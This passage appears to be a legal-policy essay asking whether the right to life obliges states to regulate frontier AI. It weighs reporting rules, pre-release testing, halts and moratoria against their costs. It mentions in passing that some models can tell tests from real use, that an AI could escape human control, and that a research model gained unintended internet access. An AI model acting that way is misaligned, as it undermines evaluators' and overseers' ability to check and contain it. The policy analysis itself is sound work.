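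Italy's case is the best evidence that reports alone do not protect anyone. Parliamentary commissions described the dumping repeatedly from 1996, but it continued. The Court used those reports as proof of what Italy had known, not as evidence of compliance. It then looked at whether Italy had tested land, cleaned up sites and secured convictions. The US Navy's precautions show that even incomplete information can be enough to act on usefully.

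Procedural duties are therefore most likely to save lives when somebody can use the results, such as an official who can refuse a permit, a court that can cancel one, or residents who can avoid the danger. Norway's system passed because the assessment was due while officials could still approve or refuse a project. The same assessment would have protected nobody if officials had already promised to approve every project.

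### Two governments' files

Suppose two governments host frontier AI developers, and both refuse a long moratorium because it would cost too much. A court accepts that argument and asks what else they did to protect life. No court has applied the checklist to AI, but the cases suggest what each government would need to document.

| Duty | A file that meets the checklist | A file that does not |
|---|---|---|
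| Assess the risk | A study of how frontier models could cause deaths, updated as models improve, with a list of what remains unknown | A note that experts disagree |
| Inform the public | The study's conclusions, without details that would help an attacker | The same study, secret in full |
| Consider cheaper alternatives | A comparison of the moratorium with several lighter measures, including reporting and testing rules | An estimate of what the moratorium would cost |
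| Regulate | A law in force and an authority with powers to use it | A promise to propose a law "in good time" |
| Enforce | Records of inspections, penalties and the changes that followed | A law that nobody has applied |
| Act in time | Dates showing a prompt response to each serious warning | The same warning in several years' reports |
| Give reasons | An explanation, written when officials made the decision, of why they rejected a measure and when they will reconsider it | An explanation that lawyers wrote after the claim arrived |

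Most real files would fall between these. A single gap would not necessarily lose the case, since the Court looked at Switzerland's efforts as a whole and let Norway complete its assessment later. Several gaps that persist for years are much harder to defend, and so is a complete set of documents that led to no action. The government with the weaker file may be right that a moratorium would be too great a burden, but it could still lose because it could not show the court that it had done anything instead.

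## Four restrictions on frontier AI tested against the limit

Both governments in that example refused a long moratorium, but most proposals for restricting frontier AI would require much less. A court that excused a state from halting all training might not excuse it from requiring incident reports, so each measure has to be tested separately.

Druzin and colleagues make the fullest argument that human rights law already requires states to act. They argue that the duty to protect life does not depend on who or what creates the danger, since the European Court of Human Rights has applied it to mudslides, and that it would therefore cover an AI system that had escaped human control. They also argue that the danger need not be close or certain. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), the UN Human Rights Committee considered threats to Torres Strait Islanders from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years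 ahead, though it found no breach of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect them. In General Comment 36, the Committee endorsed a precautionary approach to environmental dangers. Druzin and colleagues extend this approach to AI because a duty that arose only at the last moment would protect nobody, and they quote the comment's lead author, Yuval Shany, who compared waiting to "closing the stable door after the horse has bolted".

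Druzin and colleagues also quote the knowledge test from paragraph 116 of *Osman* and consider it too narrow for grave but uncertain dangers. They do not apply the burden limit, although it appears in the same paragraph. They leave open what form regulation should take and invite other scholars to work it out. If their argument succeeds, states must do something about AI, but a government could accept it and still reject a particular measure as too burdensome.

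Opponents of regulation object mainly to the burden it would impose. McGinnis would not give up benefits he considers certain until officials know more about the danger. Castro and McLaughlin's *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a report from the Washington think tank ITIF, proposes an "innovation principle". Governments would assume that most innovations do much good and little harm, encourage them, and respond to specific problems with targeted solutions if any arise.

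This argument is flawed because different regulations impose different burdens. A halt to all training might delay many new medicines, but requiring a company to report an accident delays none.

### Reporting and incident rules

California adopted a rule of this kind, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. As enacted, it requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and to report critical safety incidents to a state office, generally within 15 days. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to notify the European Commission of those models and to report serious incidents.

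As a rough estimate, a developer that employed 50 people only to prepare reports, at $400,000 each including overheads, would spend $20 million a year. Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, an article on the company's share-offering documents. At that rate, the reports would cost about 0.03% of a year's revenue. A government office with 100 officials at $200,000 each would also cost $20 million a year.

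A small company could not pay for 50 compliance staff, but legislators can exempt small companies, as California did. A government would do better to argue that reports are useless or dangerous. Officials might miss an important report among thousands of trivial ones, and a detailed account of how a model helped someone design a toxin could leak.

These are reasons to write the rule carefully. A legislature can define which incidents count, and a government that already keeps nuclear and military secrets can protect records of AI incidents. The critics' proposals also depend on information about incidents. Officials can't devise a targeted solution to a problem they don't know about, and regulators who wait until they know more will wait indefinitely if nobody has to report incidents to them.

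Druzin and colleagues cite a case that extends the reasoning across borders. In 2001 Ireland asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea to stop Britain from opening a nuclear fuel plant at Sellafield. The tribunal would not impose such an expensive remedy on uncertain evidence. It did order the two countries to exchange information about the plant's risks, which would cost little and which it said "prudence and caution" required.

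If the duty to protect life covers frontier AI at all, the burden limit would therefore give almost no protection to a state that hosts developers but requires no information from them. The state could choose between a statute, a licence condition and an existing agency's powers to demand documents, but it could not easily defend having none of these.

### Testing and licensing before release

A year before he signed the reporting law, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. It would have required developers to assess, before releasing a model, whether it could cause or materially enable critical harm, and to take reasonable care over safeguards. The AI Act does require developers of the most capable models to test them. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested leading models before release by agreement with the companies.

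Delay is likely to cost a developer more than the tests. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged about $5.7 billion a month. If a new model would raise revenue by a fifth, delaying it a month for testing would mean forgoing about $1.1 billion in revenue. The company's owners would lose much less, because serving customers is expensive. Anthropic made an operating loss in that quarter. The cost to the state is smaller still. The British institute grew out of a taskforce that started in 2023 with £100 million of public money.

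A government's lawyers would do better to question whether testing works. A pass could give the public false confidence, because some models can distinguish tests from real use. But the duty is an obligation of means, so testing need not be perfect, and a test that finds some dangerous models is better than none. Medical scans are likewise still used even though doctors miss some tumours on them.

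*Pillbox 38* (2016), which Druzin and colleagues also cite, is a useful precedent on new products. A seller of electronic cigarettes challenged EU rules that made manufacturers notify the authorities six months before putting a product on sale. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the rules, although nobody had proved how harmful the products were. It said the legislature had to act once it knew of serious scientific information about potential risks from a relatively new product. The case concerned EU law and a rule that already existed, so it does not show that the right to life demands a waiting period for AI, but it suggests that six months' notice is an ordinary burden on an industry.

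Licensing adds a power to refuse a release, and the burden it imposes depends almost entirely on what the applicant has to prove. Suppose the law allowed a release unless tests showed that the model gave an amateur substantial help with a biological weapon. Most models would pass, and the developer of one that failed could add safeguards and try again. Druzin and colleagues suggest a far stricter standard, under which no AI product could go on the market until its potential adverse effects were "fully understood". They draw on the World Charter for Nature, a 1982 UN General Assembly resolution with similar wording. Since developers cannot fully predict what their models will do, nobody could meet that standard today, and the licence would amount to a moratorium on new releases.

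The burden limit would probably not excuse a host state that had no system for testing the most capable models before release, particularly once earlier models had shown dangerous abilities. Judges would be much less willing to say how strict the licensing standard must be. Setting it means weighing a known delay against an uncertain danger, and the margin of appreciation would normally leave that choice to the state, provided the standard was strict enough that a model could fail it.

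### Halting one model or one training run

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving any foreign national access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, so the company disabled both models for everyone, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the government feared hostile users could "jailbreak" the models, or get round their safeguards. Late in June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

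The episode makes it hard for the United States to claim that it cannot stop a model. Officials had no statute designed for the purpose, but they used export controls, and both models were offline the same night. Using export controls also made the order more burdensome than necessary, because the company could not separate foreign users from American ones and had to cut off both. A law written for dangerous models could let officials suspend one risky feature or one group of customers without affecting the rest.

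At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic took in about $185 million a day, so losing all revenue for 19 days would have cost it about $3.5 billion. The actual loss must have been far lower, since the order covered only two models. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, less than the company took in during the three months after the withdrawal. Growth that fast would hide a loss of some hundreds of millions of dollars, so the accounts cannot prove that the order did no harm, but they do show that the company survived it comfortably.

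Anthropic warned investors that similar orders could bring "significant reputational harm" whatever their outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Such harm would not appear in one quarter's sales. The order also harmed people outside the company. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban*, while the models were still offline, that more than 100 cybersecurity experts had demanded that the government reverse the order. If defenders rely on a model to find weaknesses in hospital or power networks, withdrawing it can also put lives at risk.

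A government could also abuse a power to halt models. The administration had been in dispute with Anthropic since the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Two days after the June order, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth wrote that events kept proving he had been right to throw the company out of the building, according to Fortune (2026). This shows why a state would need to give reasons for a halt and let a court review them, as *Osman* requires when officials act against a suspect, although it does not prove that the security concern was a pretext. These safeguards take time and money, though an urgent order can take effect while a judge considers it.

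Stopping a training run affects fewer people than withdrawing a product, because nobody yet depends on the unfinished model. OpenAI's pause after a research model gained limited internet access lasted eleven days, from 20 September to 1 October 2026. The cost of leaving hardware idle can be estimated from *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a paper on how companies pay for data centres. A 200-megawatt training campus costs about $8.2 billion, two-thirds of it for computing equipment. If the equipment lasts five years and the buildings and power supply last twenty, each idle day wastes about $3.4 million, or $37 million over eleven days. For a campus five times as large, the eleven-day loss is about $185 million. These figures overstate the loss if the chips can do other work during the pause.

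A developer would answer that it worries less about idle chips than about falling behind rivals. Eleven days is a short time to fall behind, though a halt with no end date would be different. OpenAI also chose to stop, knew what had gone wrong and could decide when to resume. An official who orders a halt may know less than the engineers and keep it going too long. Still, a government would find it awkward to tell a court that a two-week pause after a serious incident was an intolerable burden when one of the largest developers had voluntarily accepted a similar pause.

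The case law supports a duty to have the power to stop a model more firmly than a duty to use that power in a particular case. In *Kurt* the Court asked whether the law gave officials enough tools to deal with the danger, and a host state with no legal means of stopping a dangerous release would fail that test. Whether officials then had to use the power would depend on the evidence. Suppose a state's own testers find that a model gives an amateur working instructions for a deadly pathogen, and the developer plans to release it without safeguards on Friday. A short delay would be a small burden compared with the known danger, so the burden limit would hardly excuse officials for failing to act. If officials had only a general worry that the next model might be dangerous, the state could reasonably prefer closer supervision.

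### A moratorium lasting years

In March 2023 an open letter called on AI laboratories to pause their most advanced training for six months, but they did not. A moratorium lasting years would go much further. A government could forbid training models above a certain level of capability, or cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model.

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty opened for signature in September 2024, requires each party to assess whether certain uses of AI need a moratorium or ban because they are incompatible with human rights. Druzin and colleagues quote this provision in support of precaution, but it concerns uses, such as a particular kind of surveillance, and not the training of capable models. It also requires states only to assess the need. A government that had joined the treaty could hardly call a moratorium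 unthinkable, but it could comply by considering one and deciding against it.

Van Nieuwerburgh projects $10.3 trillion of investment in American data centres between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6% of GDP a year. Relative to the size of the economy, that would exceed the country's canal, railway, electricity, motorway and telecommunications booms. According to Rijo, Anthropic alone has committed to $895.4 billion of computing costs.

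A court should measure the cost of a moratorium by comparing the economy with and without it, rather than by using these figures. Many data centres would go on running existing models, and investors who did not build a campus would spend the money on something else, so the loss to the economy is much smaller and more uncertain.

The best recent estimate of the short-run part comes from Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), which uses the US Federal Reserve's model of the economy. He finds that data-centre construction has raised American GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is small mainly because much of the equipment is imported. He assumes that imports make up three-quarters of the extra investment, and notes that trade data suggest an even higher share. Adding the rise in share prices brings the total to about 0.6%. If both disappeared, he estimates that growth would fall by about half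 a percentage point in the next year and a quarter of a point in the year after, with nothing resembling a recession. Furman cautions that this is one model and not "the definitive truth".

A finance ministry would probably object that the model leaves out the danger from debt. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the investment of five large technology companies to exceed their operating cash flow for the first time in 2026, so they increasingly depend on loans, leases and outside investors. He warns that these arrangements increase borrowing against individual sites and obscure who owes what. If a government suddenly banned the activity that many of these sites exist for, lenders might not know which lenders were about to lose money. This is a good argument against an overnight ban, but a weaker one against a cap that a legislature announces in advance and tightens gradually.

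The long-run loss could be far greater than Furman's figures, because he leaves out productivity gains. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff, find that the effects of AI on productivity and employment appear small so far, and that most firms use it lightly or not at all. McGinnis's "certainty of substantial benefits" therefore depends mostly on future developments, as the fear of catastrophe does. A moratorium would leave people with the models they already have but deny them the benefits of better ones, which might include cures for several diseases or might be more modest.

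### What the risk would have to be

Economists deal with this kind of uncertainty by asking how large the benefit would have to be to justify the cost. Suppose a country about the size of Britain has 68 million people, values each life saved at £2 million and would lose £15 billion from a moratorium. These are assumptions, not official figures. Saving everyone would be worth £136 trillion (68 million times £2 million). The £15 billion cost is about 0.00011 of that, so the moratorium would be worth its cost if it cut the risk of everyone dying by at least about 1 in 9,000.

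That is a very small reduction. Someone who put the total risk at 1% would only have to believe that the moratorium removed about a ninetieth of it. If they put the total risk at 1 in 100,000, they could not justify the moratorium on these figures even if it removed all of the risk.

Suppose the moratorium also delayed medical research and 15,000 people died as a result. At £2 million each, these deaths would add £30 billion to the cost, twice the financial loss, and the necessary cut would rise to about 1 in 3,000.

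Published estimates can replace some of the assumptions for the United States. Jones (2025) uses a value of about $10 million per life in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, and describes it as typical of American policymakers. At that value, the lives of 340 million people are worth $3,400 trillion. Furman's figures imply a GDP of about $34 trillion, so a moratorium that kept output 0.6% lower for three years would cost about $600 billion. A loss of 5% a year over the same period, an arbitrary figure to allow for missed growth, would cost about $5 trillion.

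All these results assume that the state's action delivers the whole expected cut in risk. If developers elsewhere carry on, it may deliver much less. Suppose a worldwide halt would cut the risk by 1 in 5,000. In the country of 68 million people, that would save an expected 13,600 lives, worth £27.2 billion, so a moratorium costing £15 billion would be worth it. If the state acts alone and achieves only a tenth of the cut, the moratorium saves an expected 1,360 lives, worth £2.7 billion, and costs more than five times its benefit.

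| Assumed cost of the moratorium | Cut in risk needed, if the state's action has its full effect | Cut a worldwide halt would have to offer, if one state alone achieves a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| £15 billion (68 million people) | 1 in 9,000 | 1 in 900 |
| £15 billion and 15,000 lives lost to medical delay | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 300 |
| $600 billion (340 million people) | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 570 |
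| $5 trillion (340 million people) | 1 in 680 | 1 in 68 |

A tenth is itself a guess. The United States might achieve more because so many developers are there, and a country with no large developer might achieve almost nothing. If a halt let a less careful rival take the lead, it could even increase the risk, and then even a small burden would not be justified.

The table also counts only the state's own residents. If the first calculation included eight billion people at the same value, the necessary cut would fall from 1 in 9,000 to about 1 in a million. European judges would probably not accept including everyone, since they have been reluctant to extend states' duties to people abroad. General Comment 36 gives more support to a claimant who argues for counting them.

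Other economists reach similar conclusions by different methods. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI is justified in most of the cases he considers, even when future generations are given no weight. On Furman's figures, that is about $340 billion a year for the United States. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a benevolent planner who would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid catastrophe, even at the very low odds associated with the computer scientist Yann LeCun. But in that model the sacrifice guarantees safety, which no real measure does. Jones's finding also concerns spending to reduce the risk, so a government could cite it to support a large safety research programme instead of a halt.

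Jones compares the danger with Covid-19, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. The comparison helps a claimant because it shows that governments have accepted very large burdens to protect life. Its help is limited, though, because people were already dying of Covid, and governments chose those restrictions themselves without an order from a human rights court.

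Some economic models support the other side. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes earlier work by Jones on when explosive growth from AI would be worth an existential risk. Jones found the growth worth the risk only if people still valued extra income highly after becoming very rich, or if they expected AI to lengthen their lives considerably. A human rights court would take longer lives more seriously than extra income, because the people who might gain those years have a right to life too.

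### Why a court might refuse the arithmetic

Judges have good reasons to distrust these calculations. The most important number, the cut in risk, can't be estimated from past cases because there are none. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (2023), Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, praised an early version of Jones's work but noted "huge uncertainty" about its underlying parameters. If one expert witness says that a moratorium would cut the risk by 1 in 100 and another says 1 in a million, the judge can use the table to calculate a precise answer from either figure, but not to choose between them.

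The value of a life is also less reliable for large risks, because it comes from how people treat small ones. In Jones's own example, each person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than the average American's share of a year's GDP. To avoid certain death, each would pay $10 million, which hardly anyone has.

A third objection is that the method can justify almost anything once everybody's life is at stake. Broughel's *Rules for Robots*, a paper on AI regulation, urges policymakers to avoid "Pascal's mugging". In this thought experiment, an unarmed stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomical reward or threatens an astronomical harm. If you multiply the tiny chance that the stranger is telling the truth by a large enough stake, you always hand over the wallet. The burden limit would have little effect if a claimant had to show only a cut of 1 in 9,000,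 because claimants could then try the same argument against some kinds of virus research, and perhaps against technologies that nobody has invented yet.

Supporters of strong precaution can answer part of this without the stranger's astronomical numbers, because many AI researchers' estimates of the danger are nowhere near that small. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley separate the case for preventing catastrophes from longtermism, the view that the welfare of distant future generations should weigh heavily in present decisions. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on catastrophic risk. They reject a policy based on longtermism because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today, which a democratic government could not impose. Their approach fits human rights law fairly well, since the people who bring claims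 in court are also alive today.

An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, describes the "maximin" rule, under which a policymaker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of how likely that outcome is. If the worst result of regulating AI is slower growth and the worst result of not regulating it is mass death, the rule favours regulation. It does not clearly favour a moratorium by one country, whose worst result might be that a reckless foreign developer builds the dangerous system anyway. Judges would also be wary of ignoring probabilities, because they have to decide what was reasonable to ask of officials.

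If a court refused to rely on numerical estimates, it would have to reject them from both sides, so a government could not dismiss the claimant's probabilities as guesswork and then present its own forecast of lost growth as fact. Judges could ask whether the government had studied the question seriously before deciding, as they did in *Hatton*, and whether it had compared a moratorium with cheaper measures. If the cheaper measures would remove most of the risk, only the remaining risk can justify the cost of a moratorium.

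On current case law and evidence, a claim that the right to life requires one state to impose a multi-year moratorium would very probably fail. The moratorium would burden the whole economy, its benefit would depend on what other countries did, and experts disagree about the size of the danger. To reject the claim, a judge would only need to find that the state could reasonably choose something else, even if the moratorium was a good idea. The claim would be stronger if the main AI powers agreed on a common limit, because a state that then refused to apply it could no longer say that it was acting alone.

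A state could still choose a moratorium. Druzin and colleagues describe a weaker reading of the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty permits restrictions but does not require them. In a trade dispute over a French ban on asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeal body said that governments need not follow majority scientific opinion and may rely in good faith on a "divergent, but qualified and respected, opinion". A government that believed the more worried AI researchers could defend a moratorium on similar grounds, though it would still have to respect developers' property rights and show that the measure was proportionate.
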